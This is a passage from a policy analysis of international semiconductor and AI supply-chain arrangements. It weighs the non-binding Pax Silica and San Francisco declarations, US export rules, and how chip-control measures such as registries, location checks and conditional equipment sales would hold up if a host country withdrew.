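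The declaration has no legal force either. *Pax Silica*, by the Spanish think tank Elcano Royal Institute, calls it a non-binding declaration of intent that introduces no new semiconductor policies, and Tao reports that the European Commission also calls it non-binding. French critics nevertheless see the initiative as an attempt to "colonize Europe". They may be reacting to the help members get in buying American AI products, which is likely to affect whose products Europe buys. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* notes that foreign companies appear unable to join the related American export programme as sellers.

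Pax Silica offers its members access to chips, but commits in its declaration only to trying to provide it. After India signed, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) observed that the arrangement had so far come with no licensing requirements. Pax Silica is therefore a weak form of the nuclear bargain, guaranteeing neither supply nor inspections.

On 15 November 2026, ten members signed a second text, the San Francisco Declaration. The Tribune's *India, US, 8 other nations sign pact to safeguard AI supply chains* describes it as a promise to treat protecting these supply chains as a "shared endeavour". The declaration proposes five working groups, including one on supply chain cooperation and one on security, but none has export controls in its title. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints the statement, which again refers to cooperation in enforcing each country's own policies. India,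 Japan and South Korea signed the declaration, but Taiwan and the Netherlands, which controls the EUV machines, did not.

The next day, BIS showed how little the group limits its leading member when it released its November rule. The rule's licence requirements cover two of the ten signatories, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. According to Holland & Knight, chip designers based in Israel, another signatory, also cannot qualify for "authorized" status, one of the two statuses that exempt a foundry from needing a licence. Washington may have had good security reasons for restricting these partners.

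The working groups could still become useful. They bring together governments that will host fabs and governments that supply them, and they could agree on minimum conditions for subsidies or a format for chip records. Such an agreement would require less trust than a treaty, but Taiwan would have to take part.

### If one host leaves

The arrangements ask very different things of a new host, and some would survive its departure better than others.

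| Arrangement | What a new host must do | If the host withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidies with conditions | Write inspections and customer checks into its grants | Its conditions lapse, but other governments' conditions on the same company remain |
| Conditional equipment sales | Accept inspections before the machines arrive | Suppliers can withhold parts and repairs, and output falls over months |
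| Common licence | Adopt shared safety rules and refuse sales to countries outside them | It loses imported chips but can sell its own |
| Shared registry | Make its companies report every transfer | Its own companies' chips drop out of the records |
| Location checks | Allow chips to report their location abroad | Chips by American designers can still report |
| Pax Silica | Sign a non-binding declaration | It loses help with buying American products |

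Japan, which should have both a TSMC fab and Rapidus, illustrates the differences. If a future Japanese government abandoned every arrangement in the early 2030s, which is unlikely today, TSMC could keep reporting its Kumamoto output unless Japan forbade it, and location checks could still work on Nvidia chips made there. Rapidus might stop reporting and sell to buyers that other governments distrusted. Kumamoto's dies would still need HBM and packaging, most of which would probably come from South Korea and Taiwan.

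Suppliers could also cut off Rapidus's machines, but Japan could retaliate. Tokyo Electron and Japanese chemical companies supply fabs in all the other host countries, so a dispute could reduce output everywhere. Conditional equipment sales are therefore much better suited to a newcomer such as India than to a host that controls a chokepoint itself.

Nuclear exporters have tried to plan for countries leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, using plutonium from a reactor it had run while it was a member. American nuclear agreements give Washington the right to demand its equipment back if the buyer ends inspections. A contract for chipmaking machines could include the same right, though a government that had just broken an agreement would be unlikely to return an EUV machine.

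Control over parts, repairs and software is more practical because it doesn't require the host's help. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML had assured Dutch officials it could remotely disable its machines in Taiwan if China invaded. The same ability would give suppliers some protection against a host that broke its promises. The host would know this when it accepted the machines, so it might ask for a guarantee that nobody would switch them off in an ordinary trade dispute, much as buyers of nuclear fuel want protection from political cut-offs.
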